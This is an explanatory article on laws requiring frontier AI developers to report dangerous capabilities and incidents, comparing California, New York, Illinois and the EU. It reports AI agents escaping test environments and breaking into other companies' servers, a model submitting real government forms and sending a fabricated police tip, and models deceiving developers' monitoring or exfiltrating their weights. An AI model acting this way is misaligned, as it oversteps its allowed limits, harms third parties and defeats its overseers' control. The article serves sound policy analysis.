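# Mandatory reporting of dangerous AI capabilities to regulators, and the role of intermediaries

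## What is a duty to report dangerous AI capabilities, and what is it for?

A duty to report dangerous AI capabilities is a legal obligation on AI companies to tell a public authority when they learn that one of their models can do something that could cause grave harm. It falls on frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, which each law defines by its own threshold of computing power, revenue or spending. Aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and other hazardous industries have long had similar duties, but they are new in AI. The laws in force in early December 2026 mostly cover serious incidents and assessed risks, and several proposals would extend them to capabilities that a developer finds in testing.

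The case for such a duty starts from the fact that a developer tests a model before anyone outside the company can use it, so its staff are the first to see what the model can do. The state would have to warn hospitals, protect its own systems or stop a release, but it cannot do any of this unless it knows about the danger.

### Why the developer knows first

This gap is wider for AI than for most products. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model's overall performance rises fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and data, while particular skills can appear suddenly, though it acknowledges that researchers dispute this. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might do well. Skills also grow after release, as users train the model further on their own data, connect it to other software or find better ways to phrase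 requests. Models can spread beyond their approved users. After Meta announced its LLaMa model in February 2023 and let researchers apply for the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), users posted them on several websites within a week. If a thief took a model before its release, the danger would exist before the public had heard of the product.

Governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Reporting is one way out of it, because it produces evidence while the risk is still developing.

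Without a duty to report, outsiders depend on what others choose to publish. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that the public learned of the incidents of 2026 from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI firms themselves and the companies that their agents had broken into, although several jurisdictions already required reports. *Deviant Machines* (2026) borrows the criminology term "dark figure" for the cases that never enter the record. Outsiders cannot tell how many there are. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by AI agents that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and put the true number at "most likely over 80", though this is one vendor's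 rough tally.

### Four things a law can require

Suppose a developer gives a new model access to a closed network of test machines and tells it to reach a protected server. In most of its attempts, the model finds a flaw that nobody had recorded, writes code to exploit it and takes over the server without human help. The exercise affects nobody outside the company. A law could require four reports about this model, and each would give the regulator different information.

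| Kind of report | What sets it off | What the developer would write about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability finding | A test result | It took over the server in most attempts. Here are the tools it had, the safeguards that were switched off and the limits we have since put on access. |
| Near-miss report | An event that could have become an incident but did not | During the test it found a way out of the closed network and began probing another company's server. A monitor cut the connection before it got in. |
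| Incident report | An event in which a model caused harm, crossed a limit set for it, or was stolen or tampered with | It got out and broke into the other company's server. Here is when it happened, what it reached, how we stopped it and whom we have told. |
| Periodic risk summary | A date in the calendar | Over the past quarter our staff used this model for internal work. Here is our assessment of the risk and of the safeguards we rely on. |

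The capability finding is the only one of the four that a single successful test can trigger. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, place it at the start of a sequence. A hazard is a condition of the system itself, such as the ability to break into networks. The hazard becomes a "situation" once the system interacts with the outside world, and a situation can lead to a near miss or a harm event. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, but many legal definitions leave them out, so duties to report "incidents" can differ considerably.

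A rule that covers only incidents can miss a dangerous capability, as US government guidance published in October 2026 shows. The guidance, from the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, uses the administration's term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it defines an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near miss is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The model in the example did what its testers told it to do, so its success is neither an incident nor a near miss under these definitions, however alarming the result. The guidance is in any case a voluntary request for organisations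 to share control incidents and near misses with centres at NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

The distinction between a finding and an incident is less clear than the table suggests. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists the cyber information that developers could report. Its category for evidence of dangerous ability covers finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, writing and deploying malware, deceiving people into giving up access, breaking cryptographic systems, and self-replication. Its category for incidents includes a system's discovery of a new software vulnerability. The test in the example would fit both categories.

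Periodic summaries show risk that builds up slowly, without any single event standing out. These summaries matter most for models that a company uses in-house. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that if reporting is tied to the release of new models, uses unrelated to a release, such as ongoing AI research, may go unreported. New York's law requires all frontier developers to report incidents, and large ones to also submit recurring summaries of the catastrophic risk from internal use, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

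### From the test to the response

A report is useful only if five steps all succeed. Someone must detect the capability or event, classify it as reportable, and send the report, and the recipient must then sort it from the rest (triage) and act on it. To take a hypothetical example, if each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 59% of dangerous findings would lead to action. This is why a system can be weak even when the duty to report is strong.

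**Detection.** If the developer in the example had used an easier network or prompted the model badly, the model might have failed, and the company could have said in good faith that it had nothing to report. Incidents can also go unnoticed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. It also finds no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI, though mature high-risk industries have such systems. According to the TechRadar column, Anthropic said that a fabricated tip one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

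**Classification.** The company must next decide whether the facts meet the trigger, meaning the fact that makes a report compulsory once the developer knows of it. In the best-known case of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said that the breach fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities, as GovAI recounts. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the breach reportable under EU law but says future ones may not be.

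Less dramatic events are no easier to classify. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August, Anthropic's testing produced 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode. A rule that counts only harm might not have required the report, even though the model had plainly left the environment its testers meant it to stay in.

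The problem with the report itself is usually timing. According to the TechRadar column, OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. But a reporting deadline can also be too short. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a May 2026 workshop, warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. A workable compromise is a brief first notice followed by a later explanation of the causes, which is how Sidhu and colleagues describe the European Commission's approach.

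**Triage.** The recipient, the authority that must by law be sent the report, now has to judge how serious it is. "Most attempts" means little to an official who does not know how hard the test network was. Kolt and colleagues want government recipients to have security good enough to hold the information, the technical competence to understand it, the resources and legal authority to act, and independence. Few offices will have all of these at the start, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that regulators face overload as reports multiply.

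Sorting reports one by one may still miss a pattern across them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that eight of the twenty jurisdictions have no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI, and that every reporting duty it collects requires a single actor to report on what that actor controls. If three developers each filed a finding like the one in the example within a month, the important fact would be that there were three, and someone would have to compare the reports to see it.

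The NIST workshop slides list as a common pitfall the assumption that a reporting mandate can "substitute for response capability", and Sidhu and colleagues also stress that collecting incident data does not by itself reduce risk. European banking offers an example of a response to a cyber capability. Maples Group's *Ireland Update* (2026) reports that on 25 June 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, formally warned that frontier models could find flaws, write working exploits and carry out whole attacks on their own. On 7 July the European Central Bank wrote to the chief executives of the most significant banks and required action plans by 31 October, with faster patching among the priorities. The central bank could do this because it had authority over those banks. An office without such authority could not have required firms to act on a capability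 finding.

### What the duty is for

The idea of a duty to report dangerous AI capabilities took shape before most of the current laws. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues argued that regulators cannot govern a field they do not understand, and that outsiders' view of AI development was limited and came mostly from non-governmental groups. They described four complementary ways for a state to learn more about AI development: voluntary disclosure, mandatory disclosure and reporting, audits, and whistleblower protection. They argued that some reporting may have to be mandatory because voluntary measures are unlikely to suffice, and a regulator cannot enforce a safety standard without information about who is meeting it. Dangerous capabilities can also emerge during development, so rules that apply only when someone deploys a model in a hospital or a power station come too late.

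A year later, Kolt and colleagues worked out the reporting part in detail and gave it three purposes. The first is to raise awareness of risk. Developers, officials and independent experts learn when and how systems fail, and a company that hears of another's finding can check its own models for the same ability. The second is to encourage safer work. A developer that must show its test results to outsiders has less to gain from rushing, and careless firms come under pressure to adopt what careful ones already do. The third is to inform regulators, who can then aim rules at real dangers and take on those that governments are best placed to handle. In the running example, government security experts who received the finding could propose further tests of the model.

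Both papers had co-authors who worked at AI companies, so the proposal did not come only from the industry's critics. Neither paper tests whether reporting makes AI safer. Their arguments draw on finance, aviation and health care, and Anderljung and colleagues cite work on the shortcomings of mandatory disclosure.

The purposes also conflict. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. In October 2026, Jay Clayton, the head of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, cited both aims when he explained why it was considering mandatory reports. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and also wanted a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with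 the companies. Companies may find it hard to be candid with a government that is also policing them.

Kolt and colleagues concede that a legal obligation to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Unlike an incident, a capability finding exists only if somebody runs the test. A developer that expects the result to cause it trouble can choose an easier test, and the state will then know less than it did before the duty existed. Kolt and colleagues propose legal protection for those who report and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. They also warn that the authorities may lack the capacity to protect, analyse or act on the information they receive.

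An intermediary is a body between developer and regulator that receives, checks, sorts, anonymises or forwards reports. A state might want one if its regulator lacks the staff or expertise to assess the reports, or if companies would speak more freely to a body that cannot fine them.

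## What must developers report in California, New York and Illinois?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report incidents. In all three states, companies report to a government office with no intermediary. California's law came first and the other two states copied most of its definitions, so their laws usually share any gaps in its wording.

### Whom California's law covers

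Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (UC Davis Graduate School of Management, *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*).

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a "frontier model", which is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). That total includes later fine-tuning and other major modifications. A developer that intends to use that much computing power already qualifies, so the law can apply to a company before its model is finished.

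A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones must also send the state their summaries of the risk from models they use in-house.

The penalties also depend on the developer's size. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is, but the penalty section names only large frontier developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model above the computing threshold, fail to report an incident, and face no fine under that section.

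### What counts as a critical safety incident

The trigger is a "critical safety incident", and much of its meaning depends on another term, "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

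- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful federal government activity. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

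There are four kinds of critical safety incident.

**Stolen or altered weights.** Developers must report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would not have to report it under this heading. SB 53's whistleblower protections define this kind of incident more broadly and also cover theft that leads to property damage.

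**Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. On the natural reading, this means a disaster that meets the definition's threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

**Loss of control.** The developer or user loses control of the model, causing death or bodily injury. Injury to one person is enough. The law does not define "loss of control".

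**Deception.** The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the only kind of critical safety incident that requires no harm. It does not cover deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so if a model fools its monitors every time in a test of whether it can, the result is not a critical safety incident.

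In the earlier example, a model took over a server on a closed test network, as its testers had asked. This fits none of these. If the model had also escaped the network and started probing another company's server, the developer would have to report this only if the model had deceived the developer while doing so and the catastrophic risk had materially increased.

Legislators changed California's bill to meet objections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. They limited certain categories of incident to those that result in harm, folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The final text still says that timely incident reports will help the government respond if "advanced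 capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, but most of the incidents it lists become reportable only after a capability has hurt someone.

### How fast, and what the report contains

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to notify whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency, so the Office of Emergency Services may not be the first agency notified.

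The reporting form must include four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain description;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The required information is enough to alert an official but will often be too little to judge the danger. The list does not require the developer to explain the cause, say which safeguards failed or describe what it has done since. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report but does not have to. The public can report incidents through the same channel. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

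### The summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, even if no incident has occurred. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate in writing. These summaries are confidential.

This is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring developers to report capability findings. Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The framework must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Such an assessment would normally draw on test results. If the company's own engineers were using the model in the example, a careful summary would include its ability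 to break into servers, even if it had never harmed anyone.

Still, the state might not learn of a dangerous result this way. The law requires a summary of "any assessment", so a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, although it could be in breach of its own framework. The law also doesn't define "internal use". Its definition of catastrophic risk lists development, storage, use and deployment separately, so a developer could argue that a test during training counts as development rather than use. And if a company runs the test the day after it sends a summary, the state might not receive the result for three months, or longer if the company has chosen a slower schedule.

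State officials can also learn of a capability finding from a public document. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, with redactions where necessary, for instance to protect public safety. But it can publish them on the day of release, which would leave officials no time to prepare. The developer doesn't have to publish these summaries for a model that only its own staff use.

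### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final, amended version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53 and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. It applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

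New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If a developer sees logs on Monday that give it good reason to believe its model injured someone, the deadline runs from Monday, even if a committee doesn't confirm the injury until Friday. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, and SB 53 does not specify how certain the developer must be. New York has the same 24-hour rule as California for imminent danger.

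In New York, reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large frontier developers must each pay a proportionate share of the office's costs, which gives the state money for the staff who will have to interpret the reports. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out that California's law has no such charge.

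The department can also make rules, which MultiState notes may include "additional reporting or publication requirements". That could allow New York to ask for more information about capabilities without a new statute, although a rule that went far beyond the four kinds of incident might face a legal challenge. A New York developer needs the office's agreement to submit internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

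Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes an emerging common state model, because the Illinois definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York. Illinois adds yearly independent audits, starting in 2028.

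The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* sets a 72-hour deadline that starts when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The developer must report to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (a single agency) and the state's attorney general. The attorney general is also the only official who can enforce the act, with penalties on the same scale as New York's, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. The official who can sue a developer therefore sees every incident report from the start, whereas in New York the office that receives reports only has to consider passing them to the attorney general. Illinois's arrangement makes enforcement easier, but it probably makes developers less candid.

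In Illinois, large developers need not publish a safety framework until 1 January 2028, but the text gives no such later date for the internal-use summaries. Developers may therefore have to start sending summaries a year before they must publish the methods behind them.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same thresholds |
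| Trigger | Critical safety incident: weight theft or tampering that leads to death or injury, catastrophe, loss of control that causes death or injury, or certain deception of the developer | Same four kinds | Same four kinds |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours from reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule |
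| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Internal-use summaries (large developers) | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
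| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

All three laws let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard, if the state has designated that standard as at least equivalent. New York requires the developer to send the state's office a copy of any report it files under the federal standard. California and Illinois have no such requirement, so a developer could meet the duty there without sending the state anything directly.

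### California's first year

No incident report under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether developers have filed any until California's first yearly summary appears. The state's Office of Emergency Services will produce these summaries from 1 January 2027, but only with anonymised and combined information about incidents it has reviewed. New York's yearly summaries start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

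The fullest study of how California is implementing SB 53 is *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November 2026, more than ten months after the law took effect. Singer and colleagues describe the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. They conclude that the state still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also see work left to do on triaging incident information, which they name as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

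The people behind the study know the subject well, but some have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. One member of the writing group now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

### Why the threshold looked too high after the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organisations' systems. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* reports that supporters of stricter rules wanted a lower threshold so the law would cover such events. State officials had said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the existing threshold.

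SB 53 missed these hacks because of how it defines incidents. A hack that injures nobody cannot count as weight theft or loss of control, and one that kills nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage is not a catastrophe. The remaining category is deception of the developer, but an agent can slip through a gap in a network without deceiving its developer. If it does deceive the developer, the developer is the first to judge whether the episode demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it has reasons to decide that it does not. New York and Illinois use the same four kinds of incident, so their laws would have missed the same hacks had they been in force.

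Most cyberattacks and most potential harms fall outside the California and Illinois laws, though news coverage may have led people to expect the laws to cover more. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) gave cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous systems as examples of reportable incidents. The Daily Herald described the Illinois duty as covering incidents that "could cause harm".

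Others think the narrow scope is an advantage. When California's legislature was considering SB 53, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected that it would make developers spend time on "hypothetical risks" at the expense of demonstrable harms, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the final law for "building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". This is a reasonable argument against making companies report every worrying test score, but a weaker one against making them report the summer's break-ins, which had real victims even though the damage was far below the legal threshold. A lower threshold would give a small office more reports to read, but it would also let the state learn about failures of control before one causes a death.

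### What California may change

In September 2026 Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services to recommend changes to state law by 16 November. CalMatters reports that he wanted advice on how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hacks. He also asked for proposals on outside safety evaluators, independent checks of companies' safety frameworks and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

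Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. His announcement, carried by Random Lengths News, proposes expanding safety incident reporting but gives no new trigger or deadline. It also proposes that companies develop verified plans for shutting down their models and that the state gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

Fast reports would matter much more if the state had the power to order a shutdown. Under SB 53 a developer has 15 days to report an incident, unless death or serious physical injury is imminent. It then has 24 hours, but it can notify the police instead of the Office of Emergency Services. An agent that was spreading through other companies' networks might not meet the test for a 24-hour report or the definition of an incident. For the state to stop such an agent in time, the law would need a wider trigger, a shorter deadline and a clear rule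 about which office developers must notify first.

These changes would probably need a new law. SB 53 itself defines an incident, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services make regulations only to recognise equivalent federal standards. The Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier developers and frontier models every year, but not the definition of an incident. CalMatters reported that Newsom had raised the possibility of a special legislative session before he issued the order.

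If legislators removed the requirement of death or injury from the loss-of-control category, the developer would have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The incident rules would still not cover the test result in the earlier example.

### Where the developers stand

Anthropic supported SB 53 during its passage, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. The committee cautioned that some of these positions might predate the final changes.

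OpenAI has moved towards supporting stronger state rules. It opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times. In August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, it called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

By September both OpenAI and Anthropic had said they would commit to third-party monitoring, according to CalMatters. Outside monitors might notice an incident that a company's own staff had missed or played down. But a company can agree to monitoring without accepting a wider legal duty to report to the state. Newsom signed two laws on outside evaluators in 2026, but neither requires companies to use such evaluators.

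## What must developers report in the European Union and in China?

The European Union comes closer than California, New York or Illinois to making developers hand over their test results. Its AI Act requires the developer of a very capable model to tell the European Commission that the model exists and to report serious incidents. Developers that follow a voluntary code also report on each new model, including their test results, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. China's reporting deadlines are much shorter, but they apply to cybersecurity incidents that have already done damage.

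The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models that were on the market before the duties began have a grace period until August 2027, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

### Notifying the Commission that a model exists

The strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the three US states.

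Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. The developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, which the Commission can accept or reject. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk without having been notified of it.

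The notice gives officials early warning of a powerful model but little information about what it can do. In the earlier example of a model that took over a server on a closed test network, the AI Office would learn from the notice that the model existed and roughly how much computing power went into it, but not that it had taken over the server.

### Test results in the model report

Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, including by simulated attack, and to assess and reduce the risks. It does not require developers to submit test results as they get them, but a separate article requires them to keep technical documentation that includes the results and to provide it when the AI Office asks.

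The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, goes further. Independent experts drafted the code, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Markus Anderljung, whose 2023 paper argued for mandatory reporting, was one of the chapter's vice-chairs. Signatories must file a "Safety and Security Model Report" with the AI Office before they place a model on the market. The report covers the model's characteristics and how the developer assessed and reduced systemic risk, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

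The report must describe the tests, their results and the resources the testers had, and include samples of what the model produced. The developer must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what conditions would make it unacceptable. The code calls for results from a "fully elicited" model, meaning the testers tried to draw out everything it could do. A weak test with the safeguards left on would not meet that standard.

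If the developer in the example had signed the code and then released its model in the EU, the model report should therefore include the server takeover, even if nobody had been harmed. This makes the model report a form of capability reporting, although its deadline depends on when the model is released rather than when the ability is discovered. A developer that found the ability in March and released the model in September could wait until September to tell the AI Office. In some cases it could send a shorter interim report on release and the full one up to 15 business days later.

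The code also requires a signatory to update its report after release if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for releasing the model no longer holds, and to review the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. But putting a model on the EU market is what triggers the model report, so a model kept off that market doesn't trigger one, even if the developer's own engineers use it every day. California's internal-use summaries do cover such a model, despite their weaknesses.

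### Who signed, and what the others must show

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab48. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

A developer that does not sign the code must still meet every duty in Article 55. It can use other appropriate methods, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes, but it must persuade the Commission that they are adequate. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the developer compare its own measures with the code and explain the differences, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that they can expect "increased trust".

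So the model report is strongly expected but not legally required. A company that has not signed the code could meet its obligations without filing a report in that form, if it could show in another way that it had assessed and reduced the risks.

### How fast developers must report an incident

The Act's deadline for reporting incidents is vague. Article 55, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires developers to report relevant information about an incident and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The code turns this into four fixed deadlines, which start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

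| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines start to run once the developer reasonably suspects that its model was responsible. The first, third and fourth deadlines match those the Act sets for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The drafters added the deadline for cybersecurity breaches for general-purpose models.

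Signatories then send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports include a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective action and a root cause analysis, which is far more than California requires. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

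The code also requires signatories to look for incidents by monitoring outside sources such as news reports, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users and other companies a clear way to report problems. But the law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the code leaves open the criteria for reporting a serious incident, which gives developers some leeway.

### Does a serious incident require harm?

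Much of that leeway comes from the definition in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes in full. A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
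- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article by Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, argues that the whole reporting duty depends on this definition and that it fits frontier models badly. Legislators first wrote the Act for AI systems with a specific purpose. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they added rules for general-purpose models, the components from which such systems are built, but did not change the definition of an incident.

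Bastians and Herbosch test the definition on the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, nobody was hurt, and the public record shows no sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The remaining category is harm to property, which seems to cover only physical objects. On a literal reading, then, OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in, even though it was one of the most serious AI incidents of the year.

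The wording supports them, because "leads to" requires an outcome and all four outcomes are actual harms. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) on the parallel duty for high-risk systems requires an incident to be the cause, or the likely cause, of one of these harms. "Likely" allows for doubt about whether the system caused the harm, but a harm must still have occurred. The guidance does not cover Article 55, so it does not directly settle any question about frontier models.

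The third outcome, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, could include a breach of data protection law. An agent that broke into a server and copied thousands of medical files might therefore trigger a report even if it caused no physical damage. That would depend on whose data it took and how serious a court considered the breach.

The Commission has tried to close the gap for hacking. According to the Institute for Law & AI article, its guidelines on general-purpose models treat "serious cybersecurity breaches" involving a model or its physical infrastructure as serious incidents. Examples include cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights out of a secure environment, by a thief or by the model itself. On this reading, a developer would have to report stolen weights even if nobody had yet used them to hurt anyone, which California does not require.

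The guidelines are less clear about attacks by a model on somebody else, because "related to the model" could mean only attacks in which the model is the target. Bastians and Herbosch argue for the wider reading because the guidelines mention self-exfiltration, in which the model itself acts, and because the code lists cyber offences by models among the risks that developers must address. Their argument is persuasive, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court, and no EU court has ruled on the question.

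Even under the Commission's reading, the duty to report applies only when an event has occurred. The server takeover in the example was a successful exercise on the developer's own machines, so it would count as neither a harm nor a serious breach. Nor would a test in which a model gave expert help with a biological weapon. Bastians and Herbosch want the AI Office to state that the duty covers attacks by models, near misses that reveal a material increase in systemic risk, and similar increases in other areas such as biological weapons and loss of control. They think the present text could support this if courts interpret it according to its purpose.

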